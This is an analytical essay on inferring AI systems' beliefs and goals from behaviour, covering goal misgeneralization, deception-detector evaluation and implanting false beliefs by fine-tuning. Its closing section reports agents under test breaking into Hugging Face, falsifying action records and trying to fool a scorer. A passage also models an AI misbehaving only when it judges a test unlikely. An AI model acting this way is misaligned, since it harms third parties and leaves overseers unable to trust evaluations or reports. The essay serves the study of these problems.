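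Armstrong and Mindermann divide a policy π into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and includes the agent's reasoning, its biases and any false beliefs. A planner and reward function fit the agent if *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function fits every policy, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. If we knew an agent was perfectly rational, we could remove most of the ambiguity by testing it in enough different environments. But if we don't know how rational it is, more tests won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume we know the whole policy.

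Consider a network that heads for the exit in every maze. A sensible reading is that it wants to reach the exit and is good at finding routes. But three strange readings also fit:

- The network wants nothing, and its planner produces these movements whatever the reward is.
- The network gets a reward for each movement it makes, simply because it is the movement that it makes, and it always chooses the highest immediate reward.
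- The network gets a penalty for each movement it makes, and it always chooses the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can generate the enormous list of mazes and movements that the last two readings seem to need. It computes what an agent that wanted to reach the exit would do, and then rewards exactly that. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Given a program for *any* pair that fits, a few extra lines will calculate the policy and turn it into one of the strange readings. So in any reasonable programming language, the strange readings are never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

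We can also reverse the sensible reading with little added complexity. If a planner *p* is good at getting what an agent wants, we can define a planner that is equally good at getting the opposite, and pair it with the opposite reward. On this reading, the network wants to stay away from the exit but is very bad at doing so. This resembles reversing both brackets in the two-door formula. We can't rely on simplicity to choose between the two readings, because a program that picks the lowest score need not be longer than one that picks the highest.

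Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that for humans the sensible reading is *more* complex than the strange ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone wants would have to state how much of each choice comes from such biases. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias, so the account would contain information that the policy doesn't determine. The argument is plausible for people but less so for a simple maze network, which may have few biases to describe. The reversed reading is a problem in either case, because it is always about as simple as the sensible one.

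A machine that tries to serve someone's interests without knowing her reward function could serve them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It implies that, whatever the machine does, under at least one reward function it will fall short of the best possible outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't learn these from behavior alone. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody wants.

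That conclusion seems right about policies, but an observer can also examine a network's internals. Suppose she finds that one part of the maze network tracks the position of the exit and another compares routes to it. The interpretation that the network has no goals can still be written as a short program, but that isn't the program the network is running. The requirement that realizers be natural, which helped rescue Ramsey sentences from Newman's problem, would count against this interpretation for the same reason.

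### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

We can infer more from a system's choices if we already know either its beliefs or its goals. Richens and colleagues compare three problems. In planning, we know how the environment works and what the goal is, and work out a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, we know the environment and the policy, and work out the goal. Their theorem covers the remaining case, in which we know the policy and the goals, and work out how the environment behaves.

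The agents they consider receive their goals as instructions, and one agent may receive many different goals. Suppose a robot stands beside a lever that sometimes opens a hatch, and the tester gives it this instruction: either press the green button and then pull the lever ten times, with the hatch opening more than *k* times, or press the red button and then pull the lever ten times, with the hatch opening at most *k* times. A competent robot will press the button that gives it the better chance of success. If each pull has a 70 percent chance of opening the hatch, the robot will press green when *k* is 6, because the chance of at least seven openings is about 65 percent. It will press red when *k* is 7, because the chance of at least eight openings is about 38 percent. By finding where the robot switches, the tester can estimate that the hatch opens about 70 percent of the time, without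 looking inside the robot or touching the lever.

The proof uses either-or goals of this general kind. Richens and colleagues call the number of subgoals that an agent has to achieve in order the depth of a goal. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its policy determines an estimate of each transition probability *P*, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

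> √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that does as well as possible (δ = 0) and a transition with a probability of ½, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.05 when *n* is 201. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound is about 0.14 when *n* is 51, so even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a good deal if it can pursue long goals. But if an agent pursues only immediate results, nobody can recover anything about these probabilities from its policy, even if the policy is optimal. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a short-sighted policy that is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

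They also tested the method on agents trained in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The theorem covers only agents that follow a deterministic policy and see the complete state of a finite environment whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment and to random behavior.

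This result is stronger than an older theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often summarize as "every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates." As Richens and colleagues explain, that theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, such a regulator has a deterministic policy. A network that goes left whatever it sees also has a deterministic policy, and it needs no information about the doors.

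But the new theorem recovers how the environment actually works, which may not be what the agent *believes*. Suppose we tell the two-door agent to fetch the apple and it reliably does so. Its policy then contains the information that the apple is on the left. This holds whether the agent wants the apple and has correct beliefs or wants the battery and has reversed beliefs, since it goes left in both cases. Richens and colleagues make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They show that to recover the agent's own model of the world, we have to assume that it has one and that it does nearly as well as possible at the given goals *according to that model*. The second assumption excludes the battery-seeking agent before the method is applied.

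### Changing the odds

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a related result earlier, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, where the goal stays the same and the environment changes. They assume that we know the agent's utility function and that its decision does not affect the facts on which success depends, as a weather forecast does not affect the weather. If the agent adapts optimally to a large range of changes in the environment, we can almost always recover from its policies the probabilities and causal relations among all the facts that affect its success. If it adapts well but not perfectly, we can recover them approximately.

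Changing the environment can help a tester work out what an agent believes. Suppose an agent choosing between two doors wants the apple, and its credence that the apple is on the left is 0.75. The tester announces that, with probability *q*, she will put the apple on the right and the battery on the left, and will otherwise leave both where they are. The agent's credence in left is now 0.75 × (1 − *q*). This falls to ½ when *q* is ⅓, so the agent goes left for smaller values of *q* and right for larger ones. A tester who sees it switch at ⅓ can calculate the original 0.75, using Ramsey's method of measuring a credence by finding the point at which the agent is indifferent.

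The announcement also makes the critic's position harder to defend. Suppose the agent really wants the battery and has a credence of 0.75 that it is on the left. Before the announcement, it would go left, just as the other agent would. But the tester is offering to move the battery to the left, so as *q* rises, this agent has even more reason to go left and never switches. If we see a switch, the critic has to say that the agent misunderstood the announcement as well as the original scene. Richens and Everitt rule this out by assuming that the agent adapts correctly to every change.

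### What an agent will do next

Even if we know an agent's goal, and know that its beliefs about its present environment are correct, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, with a theorem that also identifies when some prediction is possible. They assume that we can observe the agent's utility, that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its own causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it trained.

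Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Some patients have improved blood pressure and some do not. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds, and with which blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that improves everyone's blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree about every ordinary patient but disagree about these new ones. This is the number of successes that each model predicts among five typical patients:

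| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 2 | 3 |
| With the second drug, model A | 1 | 4 |
| With the second drug, model B | 4 | 2 |

For patients on the second drug, the system will choose treatment 1 if it has learned model A and treatment 0 if it has learned model B. Its behavior with ordinary patients does not show which model it has learned, even though we know exactly what its goal is.

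Other observations would have let us rule out a treatment. Suppose that 90 percent of ordinary patients already had improved blood pressure, and that treatment 1 succeeded in 80 percent of all patients and treatment 0 in 20 percent, with all the successes among those whose blood pressure had improved. The second drug changes only the remaining 10 percent. At worst, the system believes that treatment 1 will fail in all of them, for a success rate of 80 percent. At best, it believes that treatment 0 will succeed in all of them, for a success rate of 30 percent. So it will choose treatment 1 whatever it believes about them. The theorem generalizes this comparison of worst and best cases. Bellot and colleagues also prove that when the comparison fails to rule out a choice, some model that fits all the observations would lead the system to make it.

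They also show that we can't always infer from an agent's behavior whether it regards its own decisions as fair or harmful, since those judgments too depend on its causal model. The result is sobering because they gave the observer more information than she would usually have. Prediction isn't hopeless, though, because the more often the agent has already faced the conditions that a change will impose on everyone, the fewer of its choices remain uncertain.

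The results differ in what they let the observer assume:

| | What the observer already knows or assumes | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Preferences among bets; the subject maximizes expected utility and understands the bets | Credences and utilities |
| Savage | Preferences among all acts; utility is the same in every state | One probability function and one utility scale |
| McGregor and colleagues | The complete policy | At least one belief-goal pair fits, and usually many do |
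| Armstrong and Mindermann | The complete policy and the environment | Any reward function fits, and simplicity does not select the right one |
| Richens and Everitt | The utility function; good policies for many changes in the environment | A causal model of the environment |
| Richens and colleagues | The goals; a good chance of success at long ones | How actions change the environment |
| Bellot and colleagues | The utility; correct beliefs about the training environment; choices that are best by the agent's own model | Sometimes, which choices it will not make after a change |

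### Can we take the goal as given?

The last three results start from a known goal. Developers know which goal they trained for, but the system may have acquired a different one, as the booking model did when it learned to seek low advertised fares. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under all the conditions that occur in training. In one example, a system is trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if the engineer never makes a mistake in training, the system could learn either to identify correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. The two goals lead to different answers only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

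Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce a system with the wrong goal. They note that Bellot and colleagues allow an agent to pursue a substitute for the intended goal, but only if the two remain correlated after the environment changes. Predicting the engineer's opinion may no longer correlate with correctness once the faults become subtle enough.

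This ambiguity is easier to resolve than the one between the apple and the battery. The code checker's two possible goals call for different answers on some inputs, so a tester can look for subtly faulty code, confirm the fault by other means, and see whether the system approves the code. If it does, it may be predicting the engineer's opinion, or it may be trying to identify correct code and have missed the fault. To tell which, the tester needs evidence that the system recognized the fault, or a way to change its beliefs about the code without changing its goal, as some experiments on trained networks try to do.

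## Experiments that separate a network's beliefs from its goals

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to show that a network can learn a goal its trainers did not intend. They trained networks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior leads to reward. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. A program generated many different levels, so a network could not succeed by memorizing a few. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

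The trained networks reliably reached the coin. The researchers then moved it to random places in new levels. The character still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the network kept its skills but seemed to use them for something other than the intended reward. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

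A character that runs through a level will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so counting coins can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment, with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

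When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in 2 percent of the training levels, the networks pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a training level, and the agent learned to go after coins anywhere in the level. So networks of this kind can learn to find a coin, but the original training never required them to.

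### Wanting the end, or expecting the coin there

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the original network learned to move right rather than to the coin. But they remark that an agent trained with a fixed coin might not recognize the coin in another position. This suggests that the network may instead want the coin and expect it to be at the right-hand end.

In training, both readings predict the same moves. In the test levels, the character often runs past a coin in plain view, which seems to count against the second reading. A woman who believes her keys are in the hall will still pick them up if she notices them on the kitchen table. To keep the second reading, we have to add that the network doesn't notice the coin or doesn't recognize it. That would be bizarre in a person, but a network that has only seen coins beside walls may respond only to the two together.

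To test whether the network was trying to go right or to reach the wall, the researchers also let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The character reached the wall 114 times, and each time went through and kept going right. This is strong evidence against the wall as the network's goal. It doesn't count against the second reading, though, because an agent that wanted the coin and hadn't found it at the wall might also keep going right.

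We might instead omit the coin and see whether the character turns back to search for it. This would be a good test for a person, but a failure to turn back would tell us little about these networks' goals. They were feedforward, so they kept no memory of earlier images and had no record that the character had already searched the right-hand end.

Evidence from inside the network is more helpful. The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. We would expect these results if the network had learned to value the end of the level, but also if it could not recognize the coin.

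The critic also gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall, just before the actor moved it through the wall and past it. The two components had learned to favor different things, so the network may not have a single goal. The actor matters more for explaining the network's moves, because it selects them.

To decide between the two readings, a researcher could look in the actor for a pattern of activations that tracks the coin's position. Suppose she finds one and changes it to what it would be if the coin were on the left. If the character turns left, the network wants the coin and had failed to detect it. If the character keeps running right, the network has the information but doesn't use it, which favors the first reading. If she finds no such pattern, then by Stalnaker's causal condition it's hard to see why we should credit the network with any belief about the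 coin, including the belief that it is at the end.

The first reading seems better on the present evidence, because the second has to assume a particular inability to recognize coins that explains nothing else. The choice matters in practice because, if the second reading were right, we could repair the network by teaching it to recognize coins, without changing its goal.

### Keys, chests and false beliefs

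In a second game from the same study, the belief and desire explanations of the behavior are more evenly matched. The character collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. The test reversed this ratio, and the character went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

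Langosco and colleagues describe the network as having learned to collect keys. But an agent that wanted to open chests and believed that keys were scarce would also hoard keys. The game displays the keys already collected in a corner of the screen, and the character sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. To explain this, both accounts must assume that the agent mistakes the display for part of the maze. The behavior still slightly favors the account on which the agent wants keys, because an agent that wanted chests should at least have opened the ones that remained.

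Langosco and colleagues also propose a mathematical test for whether a system is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable a path is if the system is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the system is following a fixed routine. They tried the test in a small grid of squares. When they moved the target and the character still went to the target's old square, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the character was pursuing a goal. When the character got stuck, the probability was 0.0674.

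The test distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. But the candidate goals were all of the form "reach this square", and there were no candidate beliefs. An agent that wanted to reach the target, but wrongly believed it was still in its old place, would take the same path as an agent whose goal was the old square. The test would identify the old square as the goal in both cases. Its result therefore depends on the assumption that the agent knows where everything is.

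### The triad with two legs missing

The CoinRun experimenters knew what a level contained and could move the coin. Language models are harder to study, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They describe an "intentional triad" of belief, desire and action, in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. We usually have a good idea of what an animal desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain a great deal, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, so we have only its actions to go on.

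This is the circularity objection as a practical problem. Like Dennett, Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does, and they don't conclude that language models lack beliefs. They accept that such attributions may not be unique. For example, a woman who says she left her keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. That vagueness is harmless, unlike confusing a desire for apples with a desire for batteries.

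To test a deception detector, researchers need examples of AI systems that are trying to mislead someone and of others that are not, and they can't label the examples without deciding what each system believes and wants. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly skeptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it probably wasn't trying to affect the owner's beliefs.

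It is also unclear what a model wants when it deliberately answers a question wrongly. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, tells the model that the right answer would help him build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, which by itself would look like a clear attempt to deceive him, but then added that it had done so deliberately. Smith and colleagues think it is better to say that the model "wanted" both to refuse and to obey the instruction about format. They allow that it might instead have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to avoid admitting it.

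### Prompts that seem to change beliefs

Researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation and assume that it believes the same thing in another. If it contradicts itself, they count the second statement as a lie. Smith and colleagues argue that the prompt in the second conversation may have changed the belief. In the instructions that precede a conversation, they told Google's Gemini that it was a different model called Qwen. Gemini then said that it was Qwen. Ordinary questioning did not change its answer, though strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes did.

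The researchers contrast this with a scenario from MASK, a collection of tests meant to measure honesty. The instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding documents after a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When the researchers told models in such scenarios that they could stop roleplaying, the models almost always dropped the character and identified themselves correctly. Gemini was probably playing a part when it falsely said the documents were safe, but the false claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

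This way of checking a belief assumes a goal, because an invitation to stop roleplaying reveals what a model believes only if the model wants to accept it. Gemini might have known that it wasn't Qwen and wanted to obey its instructions. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This is useful evidence, but an obedient model could also treat the two instructions differently, since agreeing to pretend means agreeing to a game that the other player can end, and being told "you are Qwen" involves no such agreement.

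This is difficult partly because a chatbot does little except talk. Ryle's skater revealed his doubts about the ice by staying near the bank, whatever he said. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two statements and no action to compare them with. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents that write and run software may be easier to interpret, because their actions can conflict with what they say.

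### Implanting a belief

A tester could learn more if she could change one belief and nothing else, as the engineer could in the two-door example. The closest method researchers have for language models is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues described in 2025.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a version of this method to implant false facts. For each fact, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true. A language model then produced thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook pages and academic papers, and revised them. The researchers trained another model to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep it from mentioning the fact everywhere. They never rewarded the model for acting in a particular way, so if it acts differently afterwards,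 it is reasonable to suspect that its beliefs have changed.

They compared this method with telling the model the fact in a persuasive prompt and with making small edits to the weights that seem to store the relevant knowledge. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 facts. The most plausible facts described events after the model's training data ended or gave false versions of recent events. Others were technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

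Slocum and colleagues then tested how widely each fact affected the model's behavior. One fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. To test this fact indirectly, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Both the prompts and the documents changed the model's answers to tasks like these, but edits to the weights mostly did not.

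The researchers tested in three ways whether the model would give up the false facts: they told it that someone had just trained it on something false and asked what it really believed, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the false fact, and they had a second model argue with it over four turns. The model often gave up facts it had learned from a prompt but usually kept those it had learned from documents, except for the least plausible. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference.

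A network sometimes holds a belief in one situation but not in another. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. In Schwitzgebel's terms, the model seems to be in between believing the law and not believing it.

### What the checks take for granted

If a model writes software that sets an oven to 450 degrees, we infer that it believes cakes bake at that temperature because we assume it wants the cakes to come out well. A model that still believed cakes bake at 350 degrees, but wanted to agree with its training documents, would write the same software. So the tests of how far a fact has spread assume a goal, as Geach would have predicted.

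The tests under pressure are better because they change what the model would gain by repeating the documents' claim. If its only goal is to please the user, it should go back to 350 when the user says that the documents were false and asks for its real opinion. If it still says 450, the remaining alternative to belief is a goal of repeating the documents even to people who ask it not to. Such a goal is possible but strange, and the critic also has to show that it explains the model's behavior in the oven software and debate tests.

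Maintaining a claim under pressure is stronger evidence that a model believes it than abandoning the claim is evidence that it doesn't. Slocum and colleagues infer that prompting a model with a fact never changed its underlying belief, because the model abandons the fact when challenged. But a model that sincerely believed the prompt should also change its mind when someone tells it the prompt was wrong, since that is new evidence.

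Slocum and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They trained some probes to separate true statements from false ones on general topics, then applied them to the implanted facts. Most facts implanted by prompts resembled true statements, as did most implanted by documents, and the real facts they replaced resembled false ones. This fits the suggestion that prompts can change beliefs, at least as long as nobody challenges those beliefs.

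In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller model and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes detected most of the false facts from documents, but they missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false facts. The documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and one probe partly responded to how normal a statement seemed.

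Researchers can use a probe without assuming that the model wants to bake good cakes or to tell us the truth at that moment. The probe's weakness is that somebody has to decide what it measures. If a researcher trains it on statements that are true and that the model would also expect to get credit for asserting, it may respond to either feature. Showing that it tracks belief requires cases where only one of these features is present, and to identify those cases we must already know something about both the model's beliefs and its goals.

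### From an implanted belief to a goal

These experiments mostly test whether a model has adopted a belief. Testing for a goal takes one more step. The booking model from earlier might want either a low total cost or a low advertised fare. The flight costs 60 euros before the 40-euro baggage fee, and the train costs 80. If the model has never encountered the fee, its developers can train it on documents about the fee. They can then ask it what the flight would cost a traveler with a suitcase and, separately, have it book her trip.

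| What the model wants | Do the documents change its belief? | Cost it gives for the flight | What it books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low total cost | yes | 100 euros | train |
| Low total cost | no | 60 euros | flight |
| Low advertised fare | yes | 100 euros | flight |
| Low advertised fare | no | 60 euros | flight |

The developers can infer the model's goal from its booking if it answers "100 euros", but not if it answers "60 euros", because then both goals lead it to book the flight. They therefore have to check the model's belief about the price before they interpret the booking, and in doing so they assume that it answers questions about prices sincerely.

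This assumption is about a goal, but not the goal in question. Answering sums correctly is different from preferring cheap trips, and the developers can test it on thousands of other sums. In Humberstone's terms, the account is still analytically circular, but the developers can avoid the inferential circle. A critic could reply that the model is sincere about every price except those that would reveal how it chooses trips. That would require a good deal of planning, which the developers could look for elsewhere in the model's behavior.

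The method also assumes that the documents change only the intended belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models they trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. The developers of the booking model should therefore train a second copy on documents about something irrelevant, such as the color of the seats. If that copy also starts booking trains, the fee doesn't explain the change.

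### Models that suspect a test

One belief matters especially to people who test AI systems, namely a model's belief that it is being tested. Suppose that a model would gain *g* from misbehaving in real use but lose *c* if it did so in a test. If its credence that it is in a test is *t*, its expected gain from misbehaving is

> (1 − *t*)*g* − *tc*

With *g* = 1 and *c* = 4, the model will misbehave only when *t* is below 0.2. A tester who examines it when *t* is 0.9 will see no misbehavior, just as she would with a model whose goals never favored misbehaving. She could tell the two goals apart if she could change the models' beliefs by lowering *t* to 0.05. The first model's expected gain from misbehaving would then rise from −3.5 to 0.75 and it would misbehave, while the second would behave as before.

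There is some evidence that models notice artificial tests. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter various instructions in real use. All the models except Gemma found most of the MASK scenarios much less plausible than instructions written by real users. Asking about real use might have made the models suspicious, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write each instruction. It very often guessed a researcher in AI safety or machine learning for MASK, but rarely did for the real instructions. Neither result shows that a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody raises the subject, but a model that recognizes tests so easily when asked may well do so without being asked.

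Sutradhar and Roger wanted a tool that could change such beliefs without retraining the model for each one. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, and placed each fact in a marked part of the prompt before the documents about it. They hoped the model would learn to treat any fact in that position as something it knew. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and tested it on facts that had not appeared in training.

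An answer counted as a sign of belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source. By this measure, the original model believed 9 percent of the facts when asked simple questions. The rate was 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The beliefs were less stable than those from training on a single fact, and the model gave them up more often when a user insisted they were wrong.

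The second half of that measure is meant to exclude a model that merely follows its instructions, but a model can do that without saying so. Sutradhar and Roger raise this problem with their own final stage of training, which rewarded the model for acting on a fact and never mentioning the prompt. They note that this might teach the model not to mention the source without changing how much it believes the fact.

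The researchers therefore also checked the model's internal states. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words those activations make the network more likely to produce. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. In the trained model, these words were no more common for a false fact than for a true one. This is better evidence than the answers alone, because it doesn't depend on what the model outputs. But the researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so it might miss doubts that the trained model represents differently.

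The results were weakest for the beliefs testers most need to change, such as whether a model thinks it is in a test. In preliminary experiments, Sutradhar and Roger tried to change this belief in scenarios that tempt an AI system to misbehave. The method did not clearly work better than putting the same statement in ordinary instructions or rewriting the scenario. For facts about a model's own situation, they measured only behavior, and they do not claim that the model believed those facts, since it might have been playing along.

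Asking a model whether it suspects a test helps only if honesty is one of the model's goals, since a model that hides its suspicion would answer no. Developers can't guarantee honesty by rewarding honest answers, because a system may learn a different goal from the same rewards, as Friedl and colleagues showed. Such training may still make honesty likely, but a tester who relies on it is assuming part of what she wants to find out.

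### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early explanation that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents.

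METR soon carried one out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators studied more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

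They argue that agents that only wanted the secret strings would have had no reason to attack anyone, because the agents already had a way to work them out. Each task required an agent to exploit one particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible because nobody could retrieve the string that way. Within hours, however, the agents had found another way to work out the strings, and one of them confirmed that it gave the right result.

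The agents didn't submit the strings right away because they had inferred, from the paper that introduced the tasks, that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have received full marks at once. But their interest in the scorer makes sense if we assume they held this false belief and wanted to pass. They hoped that records at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

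The investigators knew what the agents had read, so they did not have to infer the belief from the attack. The agents' other behavior also fit this belief. Some warned newcomers not to look at the strings, because they thought a scorer would penalize anyone who had seen one too early. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. One leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack when it found nothing useful about the tasks, but its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of resources.

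The agents' written reasoning supported the same conclusion, if it was part of their thinking and not a performance. There is some reason to think it was, because the agents went to great lengths to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Apparently they thought the scorer wouldn't read it, in which case they had little reason to perform. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents expected their reasoning to go unread.

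A single motive doesn't fit every agent equally well. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, which the investigators attribute partly to a general inclination to help other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Another prepared an experiment for the same purpose but canceled it minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too great. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, also describes an agent that recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Many participants also recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so a difference in beliefs about the attack probably doesn't explain the refusal.

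Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. There was far too much material for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. These analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 percent of the attackers. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified records, although the investigators found only small and obvious cases. The investigators did not study how training had produced the agents' goals.

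The investigators also could not run the most informative experiment, which would have been to give the same tasks to fresh copies of the agents and convince them that the scorer checks only the string. Copies that wanted only to pass would submit the string and stop, while copies that wanted to help the others, or to find out about the scorer for its own sake, might carry on. But about 95 percent of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and the investigators had no way to query it.
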